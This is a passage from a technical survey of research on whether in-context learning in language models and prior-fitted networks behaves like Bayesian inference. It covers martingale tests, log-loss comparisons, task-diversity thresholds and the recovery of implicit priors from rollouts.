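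The martingale property also lets us measure a model's uncertainty from its rollouts. If the property holds, the forecasts converge along a long rollout, by a theorem of Joseph Doob, and the value they converge to plays the role of the coin's bias. The variation of this value between rollouts is the model's uncertainty about the bias. More data could reduce this uncertainty, but not the randomness of a single flip. For example, after 5 heads in 32 flips, the uniform-prior forecaster gives two further heads a probability of 6/34 × 7/35, or 0.0353. If she were certain that the bias was 6/34, her forecast for the next flip would be the same, but she would give two heads a probability of 0.0311. The difference, 0.0042, is the variance of her posterior.

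### Tests on language models from 2020 to 2023

Falck and colleagues used the martingale property to test whether language models learn from exchangeable examples as a Bayesian would. They tested two sizes of GPT-3 (2.7 billion and 170 billion parameters), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt described how the data arose, stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed, and then listed them.

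The researchers used coin flips, numbers and written patient records. The coins had a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the numbers came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. Each patient record said whether the patient had a fever and whether they were diagnosed with an invented disease, which affected 70% of patients with fever and 30% of those without. The prompts with coin flips and numbers contained 20, 50 or 100 observations. The researchers usually sampled 200 rollouts per setting, each either half or twice as long as the observed data.

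They computed two statistics from the rollouts. One is the average of the first half of each rollout minus the average of the second half, which measures drift. The other measures whether a generated value is more closely related to the next value than to later ones. If the martingale property holds, both statistics are zero on average but vary by chance, so the researchers also generated 300 sets of rollouts from an exact Bayesian model and checked whether each language model's statistics fell within the middle 95% of the Bayesian results.

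This reference model's prior barely affects the interval when there is so much data. Replacing the uniform prior on the coin's bias with Beta(1, 11), which strongly favours tails, changed the interval by about 0.0001. A clear failure is therefore evidence against a wide range of priors.

Falck and colleagues kept most rollouts short because the model occasionally departs from the task, and a longer rollout is more likely to include such a lapse. If the chance of a lapse is 1% at each step, 22% of 25-step rollouts contain at least one, compared with 63% of 100-step rollouts. They also removed rollouts with outlying averages.

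| Data | Observations in the prompt | Length of rollout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models inside the Bayesian interval, but GPT-4 outside it for biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Coin flips, Llama-2 and Mistral only | 100 | 1,000 | Larger failures, with a steady drift towards 1 |
| Normal data with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All models outside the interval except GPT-3.5 |
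| Fever and diagnosis | 80 or 100 (the paper gives both) | 40 or 50 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outside the interval |

GPT-3.5's success on the normal data doesn't mean it predicted them correctly. The numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the data have a variance of 1 must generate numbers with a variance of at least 1, because her uncertainty about the mean adds to that variance.

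Falck and colleagues also examined how uncertainty changed with the number of observed flips, *n*, using a fair coin and short rollouts. They measured how much the frequency of heads varied between rollouts. For a Bayesian, this spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. It shrank at close to this rate for the larger GPT-3 model and Mistral, but more slowly for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's spread was also smaller than the Bayesian one when *n* was small. No single prior seems to explain why its spread was too small after few flips and too large after many. A prior concentrated near 1/2 could explain the small spread after few flips, but it should also keep the spread small after many.

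GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally had the worst results. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have made them less Bayesian, which would fit earlier findings that such tuning makes models' probabilities less accurate. The comparison is weak, though, because it relies on only two models, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

After fine-tuning on 10,000 records of coin flips with biases drawn from a uniform prior, the smaller GPT-3 model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks. This fine-tuning was similar to how a PFN is trained.

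Chlon and colleagues cite a martingale study by Jesson, Beltran-Vélez and Blei (2024) as further evidence that pretrained language models can fail such tests. The models that Falck and colleagues tested are at least three years old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to models released in 2026.

### Bayesian forecasters who fail the test

Falck and colleagues conclude from these results that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their hypothesis concerned exchangeable data, and the conclusion follows for a forecaster who treats the data as exchangeable. But as with order effects, a forecaster who doubts that the data are exchangeable can apply Bayes' rule exactly and still fail the test.

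Suppose a reasoner has just seen a 1. She gives a probability of 0.9 that it came from a fair coin and 0.1 that it came from a device that alternates between 1 and 0. The device would produce a 0 next, so her probability that the next value is 1 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The device would produce a 1 on the step after that, so her current probability of a 1 on that step is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

Rollouts lead to the same result. With probability 0.45 the next symbol is a 1, which rules out the device and leaves a forecast of 0.5. With probability 0.55 it is a 0, which raises the device's probability to 0.18 and the forecast to 0.59. The average of these forecasts is 0.55, which differs from the 0.45 forecast for the next symbol. The reasoner fails the test because one of her hypotheses isn't exchangeable.

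The alternating device can't explain the drift towards 1 in the long rollouts of Llama-2 and Mistral, because it produces equal numbers of ones and zeros in both halves, but other hypotheses can. Suppose a second reasoner believes that the coin is fair, but that before each flip there is a 1% chance that the record switches permanently to ones. If the last observed flip was a 0, she knows that the switch hasn't happened yet. She then gives a 1 a probability of 0.505 on the next flip, 0.61 on the 25th flip ahead and 0.82 on the 100th. A hundred varied flips are evidence against frequent switches, but they can't rule out a rare one that comes later.

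This defence of the language models is weakened by the prompts, which stated that the flips were independent and identically distributed. A reasoner who believed this would ignore alternation and switches. Doubting the statement may still be reasonable, because someone could have typed it and then made up flips that weren't independent. But forecasts based on that doubt don't suit a user who supplies real coin flips.

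A defender of the strong claim could also explain any pattern of failures by adding suitable hypotheses, much as we can describe any distribution of text as a mixture over latent tasks. The failures are therefore strong evidence only against the version in which examples are independent given the latent task. A version with more complicated latent tasks remains possible, but its defenders would have to specify those tasks in advance and use them to predict the failures.

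### The log loss of an inconsistent forecast

Chlon and colleagues argue that we should measure these failures in log loss, as they did with order effects. If data come from a Bayesian's own model, another predictor's extra loss is the expected KL divergence between the Bayesian's forecasts and its own, summed over the steps. The martingale property doesn't appear in this sum, so a violation affects the loss only through its effect on the forecasts.

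The table shows how far the two criteria can diverge. The forecast for the first flip is 1/2 in every row, and the extra loss is relative to the uniform-prior forecaster.

| Forecast after heads | Forecast after tails | Average | Martingale property | Extra loss on the second flip, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | Holds | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.52 | Fails | 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Fails | 0.147 |
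| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Holds | 0.082 |

The program in the last row ignores the data and passes the test, but it predicts much worse than the program in the second row, which fails the test.

Chlon and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with an exact forecaster that has a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. After 256 binary symbols, the extra loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the 7B model and 0.011 bits for the 14B model. With four possible symbols, the extra losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively.

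The figure of 0.020 bits is small compared with the 1 bit of entropy in a fair flip, but large compared with the loss of an exact Bayesian forecaster. That forecaster also has to infer the coin's bias, and after 256 flips it loses only about 0.003 bits to the remaining uncertainty. By a rough calculation, the 7B model predicted about as well after 256 flips as the exact forecaster would after 30. The model's forecasts differed from the exact ones by about 0.04 on average and by as much as 0.24.

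To calculate these figures, the researchers mixed 99% of the model's forecast with 1% of a uniform forecast, so that each of the two symbols had a probability of at least 0.005. The mixing can add at most 0.0145 bits to the extra loss, so it could account for much of the 0.020. It can also reduce the extra loss, because it limits the loss from forecasts that were confident and wrong. Without the mixing, the 7B model's extra loss would be at least 0.0055 bits and could be higher than 0.020.

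After 256 symbols the data outweigh the prior, so a model that output the observed frequencies would also be close to the Bayesian forecast. Chlon and colleagues looked at shorter records to separate the two explanations. They averaged each model's forecasts over several orders of the examples and calculated the KL divergence from these forecasts to the Bayesian ones and to the observed frequencies. The results for the 7B model are below, in bits. Each divergence to the observed frequencies is the sum of two figures that they report.

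| Symbols observed | Two symbols: distance to Bayesian forecast | Two symbols: distance to frequencies | Four symbols: distance to Bayesian forecast | Four symbols: distance to frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.116 | 0.878 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.134 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The model was much closer to the Bayesian forecast after four symbols, and the difference had almost disappeared after 256. The values in the last row are lower than the earlier ones mainly because averaging removes the loss from using a single order.

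The floor affects this comparison as well. After four heads in a row, the observed frequency of tails is zero, so without a floor the distance would be infinite for any model that gives tails some chance. The 1% floor raises the zero to 0.005. If the model gives tails a probability of 0.1, as the exact forecaster does, its distance to the frequencies is 0.30 bits. With a 0.1% floor, the distance would be 0.63 bits. On such records the model is clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequencies, but how much closer depends partly on the floor the researchers chose.

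The experiment rules out plain frequencies, but it doesn't identify the models' priors. Laplace smoothing, which adds one to each count before calculating the frequencies, matched the models almost as well as the reference did, and occasionally better. It also gives the exact forecast under a uniform prior. A network that had learned to adjust small counts this way would do well on the test whether or not it represented anything like a posterior.

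The models were further from the Bayesian forecast on regression. The prompts contained pairs of digits generated from a noisy straight line, and the researchers scored the models' next-digit probabilities without imposing a minimum. After 25 pairs, the extra loss was 0.388 bits for the 7B model and 0.309 bits for the 14B model. After 100 pairs, the 7B model had the lower extra loss, at 0.131 bits compared with 0.160 bits for the 14B model.

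Chlon and colleagues measured loss one step at a time, on records that the models hadn't generated, so their results don't show how the models behave in long rollouts. For example, the reasoner who expects a permanent switch to ones gives a probability of 0.99 to each flip passing without a switch. On a fair coin that never switches, her average extra loss is therefore at most 0.0145 bits per flip. This is about the same size as the Qwen models' extra losses on binary symbols, yet in her rollouts the probability of a 1 rises from 0.505 to 0.82 within 100 flips.

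The relevant measure depends on how someone uses the model. One-step loss is enough for a user who wants a forecast for the next patient. In Falck and colleagues' clinical-trial example, a drug company has results for half of the patients and asks a language model to generate the rest to help it decide whether to stop the trial early. The company counts recoveries across all the generated results, so a gradual drift could change its decision even if each forecast was nearly right.

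### Order invariance and context length

A PFN ignores the order of its examples, but this doesn't guarantee the martingale property. Order invariance only relates contexts that contain the same examples, while the martingale property relates the forecast from *n* examples to the forecasts from *n* + 1. Nothing in the network's design makes these forecasts agree. Training encourages agreement only indirectly, by moving the forecast at each length towards the same posterior predictive, and any remaining errors can differ between lengths.

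The original PFN ignores the order of its examples, but its predictions can still be inconsistent because it cannot count identical ones. Suppose it is trained on coin flips with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, and after one head it gives the exact probability of another head, 2/3. After two heads, the proportion of heads is unchanged, so it forecasts 2/3 again, although the exact forecast is 3/4. After one head and one tail, it correctly forecasts 1/2. If the flip after a single head is sampled from the network's own forecast, its next forecast therefore averages 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.61, instead of the 0.67 that consistency requires.

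For coin flips, order invariance and the martingale property together guarantee that a model's predictions come from some prior. The martingale property makes heads then tails as likely as tails then heads after any context, and order invariance ensures that later predictions don't depend on the order of those two flips. Swapping neighbouring flips therefore leaves the probability of a sequence unchanged. Since repeated swaps can produce any order, every order of the same flips has the same probability. The predictions are therefore exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem guarantees that such a prior exists.

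In a 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues tested consistency in PFNs. They sampled 100 datasets from a prior, extended them with rollouts and recorded the standard deviation of the network's predictions. On average, the standard deviation shrank over the first few steps and then stabilised. The changes were small relative to its average of 0.21. They interpret the early decline as a violation of the martingale property and the stable part as agreement with it. They describe the experiment as very small.

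The decline may not violate the martingale property, which requires the average of the predicted distributions to stay the same. Their average spread should still fall, because each added observation narrows the posterior. For example, if observations have a variance of 1 around an unknown mean, and the mean has a normal prior with a variance of 1, the exact predictive variance is 2 before any data, 1.5 after one observation and 1.33 after two, and it levels off near 1. These values are the same even if each observation is sampled from the exact predictive distribution. If Müller and colleagues averaged the standard deviations of individual predictions, as their description suggests, exact Bayesian inference would also produce an early decline followed by a plateau. Comparing the average prediction before and after each step would test the martingale property more directly.

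### Posteriors from TabPFN's rollouts

TabPFN predicts missing labels, but scientists often want to estimate a quantity such as the slope of a regression line, together with its uncertainty. Ng and colleagues designed TabMGP to obtain this from rollouts. It works as follows:

1. Start with the observed table.
2. Pick the features of one existing row at random and use them for a new row.
3. Have TabPFN predict the label of the new row, sample a label from the prediction and add the row to the table.
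4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 500 times.
5. Fit the regression to the extended table and record its coefficients.

Repeating the procedure 100 times gives 100 sets of coefficients, and their spread serves as the posterior. If TabPFN were an exact Bayesian predictor and the rollouts were long enough, the spread would reflect the uncertainty under TabPFN's own prior.

According to Ng and colleagues, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) found that TabPFN doesn't satisfy the martingale property, so they used it only for the first step of a rollout and continued with a formula that satisfies the property exactly. Ng and colleagues kept TabPFN throughout. They argue that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary for the rollouts to converge.

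A weaker condition would also be enough. At each step of a rollout, the average next forecast may differ from the current one, as long as the differences over an infinite rollout add up to a finite total. Differences that shrink like 1/*i*² at step *i* meet this condition, but differences that shrink like 1/*i* don't, because their sum grows without limit.

Ng and colleagues checked a simplified form of this condition by extending a synthetic table with two features from 100 rows to 1,100. The sum of the differences kept growing, which suggests a violation. But by that point the individual differences were smaller than the numerical precision of TabPFN's output, and rounding errors add up in the same way, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the growth came from a violation or from rounding.

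Fortini and colleagues tested a related condition on TabPFN in 2026. According to Aswadi and colleagues, the tests required so many samples that the results have been inconclusive, and a later version of the work replaces the condition with a weaker one. For example, suppose the average forecast shifts by 0.0001 in one step, while individual forecasts vary by about 0.01 depending on the sampled label. The average of 10,000 samples then has a standard error of 0.0001, as large as the shift itself. Measuring the shift to within a tenth of its size would take a million samples for that one step, and a rollout has hundreds of steps.

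Ng and colleagues instead judged TabMGP by its coverage, how often its 95% regions contain the true coefficients. They used 30 settings, 11 with synthetic data and 19 with real data, and drew 100 small datasets in each. For real data, they treated the coefficients fitted to the full dataset as the truth. They compared TabMGP with the Bayesian bootstrap, which extends the dataset by copying whole rows at random, and with a standard normal approximation. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage in each group of settings.

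| Settings | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, synthetic | 99–100% | 46–66% | 98–100% |
| Linear regression, real | 90–100% | 66–95% | 98–100% |
| Logistic regression, synthetic | 78–91% | 78–91% | 96–100% |
| Logistic regression, real | 87–100% | 68–100% | 88–100% |

The normal approximation often achieved its high coverage with much larger regions. In the synthetic linear settings, for example, its coefficients had a total variance of 1.31, compared with 0.33 to 0.51 for TabMGP. TabMGP's regions were too small in the synthetic logistic settings. In some settings, its coefficients also took about 1,000 steps to settle instead of 500.

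The Bayesian bootstrap satisfies the martingale property exactly, yet it had the lowest coverage on the synthetic linear data because its rollouts only copy the 20 observed rows and so vary too little. TabPFN probably violates the property, but its rollouts gave more reliable regions on these data because its predictions for new rows draw on a broad prior. Good coverage makes TabMGP useful for estimating coefficients, but it is weaker evidence about TabPFN itself, because regions can contain the true coefficients at the right rate even if the rollouts don't reproduce the posterior under TabPFN's training prior.

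## The prior in the training data and the prior the network learns

Rollouts from TabPFN depend on the network's implicit prior, which may differ from the prior its designers programmed. Many experiments on in-context learning involve a third prior, because researchers draw a limited number of latent tasks and reuse them throughout training.

Suppose a designer specifies a uniform prior over a coin's bias but draws only three biases from it, 0.12, 0.55 and 0.81, and generates every training sequence with one of these three. The empirical prior, which describes the training data, gives each of the three biases a probability of 1/3 and every other bias a probability of 0. The trained network's implicit prior could match the uniform prior, the empirical prior, or neither.

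After 40 heads in 100 flips, the uniform prior gives a probability of heads on the next flip of 41/102, or 0.402. Under the empirical prior, the flips almost certainly came from the 0.55 coin, so the probability is 0.550. The log loss guarantee applies to the 0.550 forecast, because it concerns the process that generated the training data, which used only three coins. But for a user with a new coin, 0.402 is the better forecast.

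### Two reference predictors

Much of the research on this gap uses linear regression, because researchers can calculate the exact prediction under both the specified and the empirical prior. The latent task is a list of coefficients *w*. Each example has an input *x*, whose coordinates come from a standard normal distribution, and a label *y* = *w*·*x* + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The specified prior draws every coefficient from a standard normal distribution. The designer samples *M* lists of coefficients, *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, where *M* is called the task diversity, and trains the network only on data from these *M* tasks.

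Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the exact Bayesian predictor under the empirical prior the memorising predictor. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the training tasks,

ŵ = *p*₁*w*₁ + … + *p*ₘ*w*ₘ, with *p*ᵢ proportional to exp(−*S*ᵢ / 2σ²),

where *S*ᵢ is the sum of squared errors that task *i* makes on the examples in the context. The generalising predictor uses the specified prior instead. For regression it is ridge regression, a standard statistical method, with the estimate

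ŵ = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*,

where the rows of *X* are the inputs in the context, *Y* lists their labels and *I* is the identity matrix. This formula does not depend on the training tasks. Either predictor then forecasts ŵ·*x* for a new input.

Suppose that each task has one coefficient, σ² is 0.25, and the two training tasks have slopes of 1.2 and −0.4. After one example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.5, the memorising predictor gives the first task a weight of 0.65 and estimates a slope of 0.65. The generalising predictor estimates 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.40.

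Suppose there are 16 examples, with squared inputs that sum to 16 and a best-fitting slope of 0.5. The generalising predictor estimates 0.49. The memorising predictor favours the first task by about 28,000 to 1 and estimates 1.20, which is far off if the data come from a new task. If the best-fitting slope were 1.1, the generalising predictor would estimate 1.08 and the memorising predictor would still estimate 1.20. The first training task could easily produce such data, and the memorising predictor would then be exactly right. This advantage on training tasks is why it always has the lowest possible training loss.

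### The task-diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of these predictors a trained transformer resembles. Each task had 8 coefficients, and each sequence had up to 16 examples. The main network had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences. Inputs and noise were fresh in each sequence, so only the coefficients recurred. With 32,768 tasks, there were about 3,900 sequences per task. Training minimized squared error, for which the best prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.

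With up to about 64 tasks, the network's errors closely matched those of the memorising predictor, so it did well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. With up to 16,384 tasks, this moved the predictions away from ridge regression, as expected, since more training on the same tasks should help a network to memorise them. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. The task-diversity threshold for this network therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

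A network above the threshold has a higher training loss than the memorising predictor, and this departure from the optimum makes it better on new tasks. The memorising predictor still does much worse than ridge regression on new tasks because the training tasks leave large gaps. A grid of 32,768 points in eight dimensions has fewer than four points along each dimension.

Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the network stores the training tasks imprecisely, which would blur the empirical prior. They replaced each training task with a small normal distribution centered on it and chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still outperformed a predictor that used this blurred prior.

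They describe such a network as non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for its training data. But in a workshop paper from the same year, *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression* (2023), Raventós and his co-authors describe networks on both sides of the threshold as behaving like Bayesian estimators with different priors. The descriptions are compatible. A network above the threshold departs somewhat from the weak claim about Bayesian in-context learning, since it doesn't fully match the conditional distributions of its training data. Its behaviour is still consistent with the strong claim, because a latent task and a simple prior account for at least the means of its predictions.

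The threshold depends on the network and its training as well as on the tasks. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network deeper or wider raised it. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large network weights, lowered the threshold. The threshold rose only to about 32,768 tasks with 16 coefficients instead of 8, and to about 65,536 with 32 coefficients and a larger network, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

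Other work on linear functions supports the general finding. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* that a small number of tasks is enough to train a one-layer network with simplified attention effectively. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) uses a different measure of task diversity and also reports a transition from a specialised solution to a general one.

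### Generalising first and specialising later

The implicit prior can also change during training while the data source stays the same. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sets of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and another on a new task for every sequence. They compared the models' predictions throughout training.

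At the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks resembled the memorising predictor, those trained on 362 or more resembled ridge regression, and the two trained on 182 and 256 tasks were in between. This transition occurs at far fewer tasks than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. The studies used different networks and noise levels and located the threshold in different ways, so no single number of tasks marks the transition in general.

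For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised in their training tasks. Carroll and colleagues call this pattern transient ridge and credit Panwar and colleagues with observing it first. Networks trained on very few tasks learned the memorising predictor directly, while those above the threshold approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

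To check that this pattern didn't depend on their choice of reference predictors, the researchers collected all the networks' predictions at many points in training and calculated the main directions in which those predictions varied. The second most important direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the memorising predictors, although the calculation included neither. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variance, so the networks also differed in many ways that these directions don't capture.

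Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They use a result from Bayesian statistics about the weights of a network, which is separate from Bayesian inference about the task in one context. For large *n*, a posterior over network weights after *n* training samples favours the solution with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + *λ* × ln *n*,

where *λ* is the local learning coefficient, roughly an effective number of parameters. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a *λ* that is higher by 20. The generalising solution then has the lower total until about 20,000 samples, because ln *n* grows much more slowly than *n*. If more training tasks shrink the loss advantage to 0.001, the switch comes at about 250,000 samples.

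Their measurements partly support this explanation. The memorising predictor's loss advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew, and the estimated *λ* of the specialised networks rose past that of ridge regression at about the task diversity where transient ridge began. However, the estimates levelled off above 32 tasks, which suggests that these networks only partly approximated the memorising predictor.

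The formula also implies that every network should eventually depart from ridge regression, but networks above the threshold never did. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training, and differences between gradient descent and Bayesian inference over weights, but they leave the question open.

### An equation for the trade-off

Wurgaft and colleagues developed a quantitative version of this trade-off and used it to predict the outputs of networks in three settings. The first was an urn task, which generalises coin flips to several outcomes. The others were linear regression and a classification task. They model a network's prediction at any stage of training as

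*s* × (memorising prediction) + (1 − *s*) × (generalising prediction).

The weight *s* is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), so it is 0.5 when η is zero and approaches 1 as η grows. After *N* training steps,

η = *γN*^(1−*α*) Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K*_mem^*β* − *K*_gen^*β*).

Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training data. *K*_mem and *K*_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. A predictor's complexity is, in theory, the length of the shortest program that implements it. No algorithm can calculate this length, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data with several compression programs and took the smallest result. A memorising predictor has to store its tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

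The equation has three free parameters. Training loss typically falls as a power of the number of steps, so the network accumulates evidence more slowly than an ideal Bayesian learner, and *α* expresses how much more slowly. *γ* scales the evidence, and *β* sets how heavily complexity counts. Early in training the complexity term dominates, which favours the generalising predictor if the memorising one is more complex. The evidence term grows with *N* and eventually favours memorisation.

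The researchers fitted the three parameters to predictions from some combinations of training time and task diversity, then tested the equation on others. They repeated this for 72 configurations that varied in network width, context length and task dimension. On average, the equation explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. For urns, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97, and for classification the average agreement was 0.92. The fitted values of *s* correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a direct measure of where each network's predictions lay between the two reference predictors.

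These are close fits for so few parameters, especially since the equation doesn't use the network's weights. Their scope is limited, though, because the tests used sequences from the training tasks and the researchers chose settings in which two predictors explain most of the behaviour. They mention that networks trained on Markov chains can follow at least four strategies.

The equation also doesn't give a prior for a network between the two predictors, because *s* depends on training and not on the context. A Bayesian unsure which prior was right would change the weight on each as she saw more data. Suppose a program instead always averages, with equal weights, the forecast for a coin known to be fair and the forecast under a uniform prior. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.109 and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.104. Any prior over the coin's bias would give these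 two sequences the same probability, so no such prior produces the program's forecasts, even though both forecasts it averages are Bayesian. If the equation holds exactly for a network halfway through the transition, that network may have no exact implicit prior.

### New predictions from the equation

Wurgaft and colleagues derived several previously untested predictions from the equation. One is that a network's move from generalising to memorising should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against *N*^(1−*α*). Another is that small changes in task diversity or training time should have the largest effect near the point where both predictors have equal weight. Their urn experiments confirmed both predictions.

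They also predicted how long a network takes to switch. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps as

*N*\* = [complexity term / (*γ*Δ*L*)]^(1/(1−*α*)).

If *α* were 0.5, halving the loss advantage would quadruple the time. More tasks reduce the loss advantage and increase the complexity, so *N*\* should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The observed times did grow this way, although the last two departed from the predicted curve. The researchers attribute this to the gradual lowering of the learning rate in that experiment, whose effect seemed to fade later in training.

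Under this account, the task-diversity threshold may be the number of tasks at which *N*\* exceeds the length of the experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues report that, even with many tasks, their networks kept moving slowly towards memorisation. They dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that more training only brings such networks closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had quadrupled the training of their smaller networks and found the same threshold, which is evidence that the threshold isn't simply due to undertraining but doesn't rule out a much later switch to memorisation.

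The two groups also measured different things, so both observations could be correct. Raventós and colleagues measured the network's distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues compared its distances to the generalising and memorising predictors. Suppose the first of these distances falls from 0.10 to 0.06 during training, while the second falls from 0.11 to 0.05. The network has moved closer to the generalising predictor, but it is now even closer to the memorising one.

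When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the networks' internal layers, the networks memorised at higher task diversities and the fitted complexity penalty *β* fell. They conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. If training favours simple solutions, a network that generalises may be the best response to its data even though it doesn't minimise the training loss.

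### Recovering a prior from rollouts

These studies compare a network with reference predictors that the researchers chose in advance. Aswadi and colleagues instead estimate the implicit prior from sequences that the network generates:

1. Generate a long rollout from an empty context.
2. Estimate the latent task from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
3. Repeat both steps many times. The estimates are approximate samples from the implicit prior.

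For the coin network, 1,000 rollouts from an empty context gave a distribution of biases close to the uniform prior used in training. Each rollout had 450 flips, which estimate the bias with a standard error of up to 0.024, so the method would miss very fine detail in a prior. Rollouts that start from a prompt give samples from the posterior instead, as in a test on the same network with 5 ones and 27 zeros.

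The method needs a network that outputs a probability distribution. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues output a single number, so Aswadi and colleagues trained new ones that assign probabilities to 256 ranges of the label. They estimated the coefficients from each completed sequence by least squares. For Markov chains, they counted the transitions and added one to each count.

### Two priors with the same prediction

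Comparing a few predictions may not reveal which prior a network has learned. Before any flips, the uniform prior and the near-fair Beta(20, 20) prior both give heads a probability of 0.5. Rollouts distinguish them, because the long-run share of heads varies across rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.29 under the uniform prior and 0.08 under Beta(20, 20).

The earlier regression example from Aswadi and colleagues has two coefficients and a single observation with input (1, 1) and label 1, so the coefficients probably add up to about 1. The example's normal prior leads to a posterior with a single elongated hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). Its spike-and-slab prior gives each coefficient a substantial chance of being zero or very close to it, so after the observation the coefficients are probably near (1, 0) or (0, 1). The average of these two possibilities is also (0.5, 0.5), although neither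 coefficient is likely to be 0.5.

For the new input (1, −1), the label is the first coefficient minus the second, plus noise. The normal prior gives a distribution for this label with one peak, at 0, while the spike-and-slab prior gives one with two peaks, near −1 and 1. Studies that use squared error compare only the averages of these distributions, which are both 0.

In this example, the full distributions differ, so comparing them by log loss would distinguish the priors. This doesn't always work, because for coins and urns the distribution for the next observation depends only on the posterior's mean, and posteriors with different shapes can therefore give identical forecasts.

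However, the prior is non-identifiable only when predictions are compared on a subset of contexts. If a network's predictions are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that its predictions on all possible contexts determine a unique prior. Rollouts use the same predictions as any other method, but they reveal the shape of the prior by combining predictions from many contexts of increasing length.

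### Urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of task, using a separate network for each level of task diversity. They used familiar contexts, generated from a training task, and unfamiliar ones, generated from a new task drawn from the specified prior. The first four rows of results below are for networks trained on few tasks.

| | Urns | Linear regression | Markov chains |
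|---|---|---|---|
| Latent task | Shares of 12 outcomes | 8 coefficients | Transition table for 10 symbols |
| Training tasks | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Recovered prior | Matches the empirical prior | Matches the empirical prior | Matches the empirical prior, less closely |
| Posterior on a familiar context | Matches the memorising posterior | Matches the memorising posterior | Matches the memorising posterior, less closely |
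| Posterior on an unfamiliar context | Similar to the familiar case | Matches neither reference | Similar to the familiar case |
| Training tasks in the test for early generalisation | 32 | 32 | 8 |

In all three families, the recovered posterior moved from the memorising reference towards the generalising one as task diversity increased. At the intermediate diversities in the last row, it approached the generalising reference first and the memorising one later in training. The threshold and transient generalisation therefore also appear in the posterior over tasks, not just in predictions. For urns, the threshold was visible only in the posterior, because predictions on the short test contexts stayed closer to the memorising predictor.

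The match may be looser for Markov chains because their transition tables have 90 free parameters, compared with 11 for the urns, while both networks are about the same size. The reference posteriors also leave out what the first symbol reveals about the chain, which could matter in a context of only eight symbols.

The regression network's posterior on an unfamiliar context is harder to interpret. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations. The network's posterior may actually differ from both reference posteriors on such contexts, which would be unsurprising because its training data contained only eight tasks. Alternatively, its rollouts may violate the conditions the method needs to recover a posterior, in which case the samples could not be interpreted as draws from one.

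The length of the rollouts may also contribute. The researchers estimated the coefficients from the whole sequence of 8 prompt pairs and 56 generated pairs. If the network behaved exactly like the memorising predictor and generated all 56 pairs from one training task, the 8 prompt pairs would still pull the estimate roughly an eighth of the way towards the unfamiliar task. The estimate would then miss the memorising posterior. For urns, the prompt made up only 16 of 255 observations, so the effect would be about half as large. Repeating the estimate with only the generated pairs would show how much of the mismatch comes from including the prompt.

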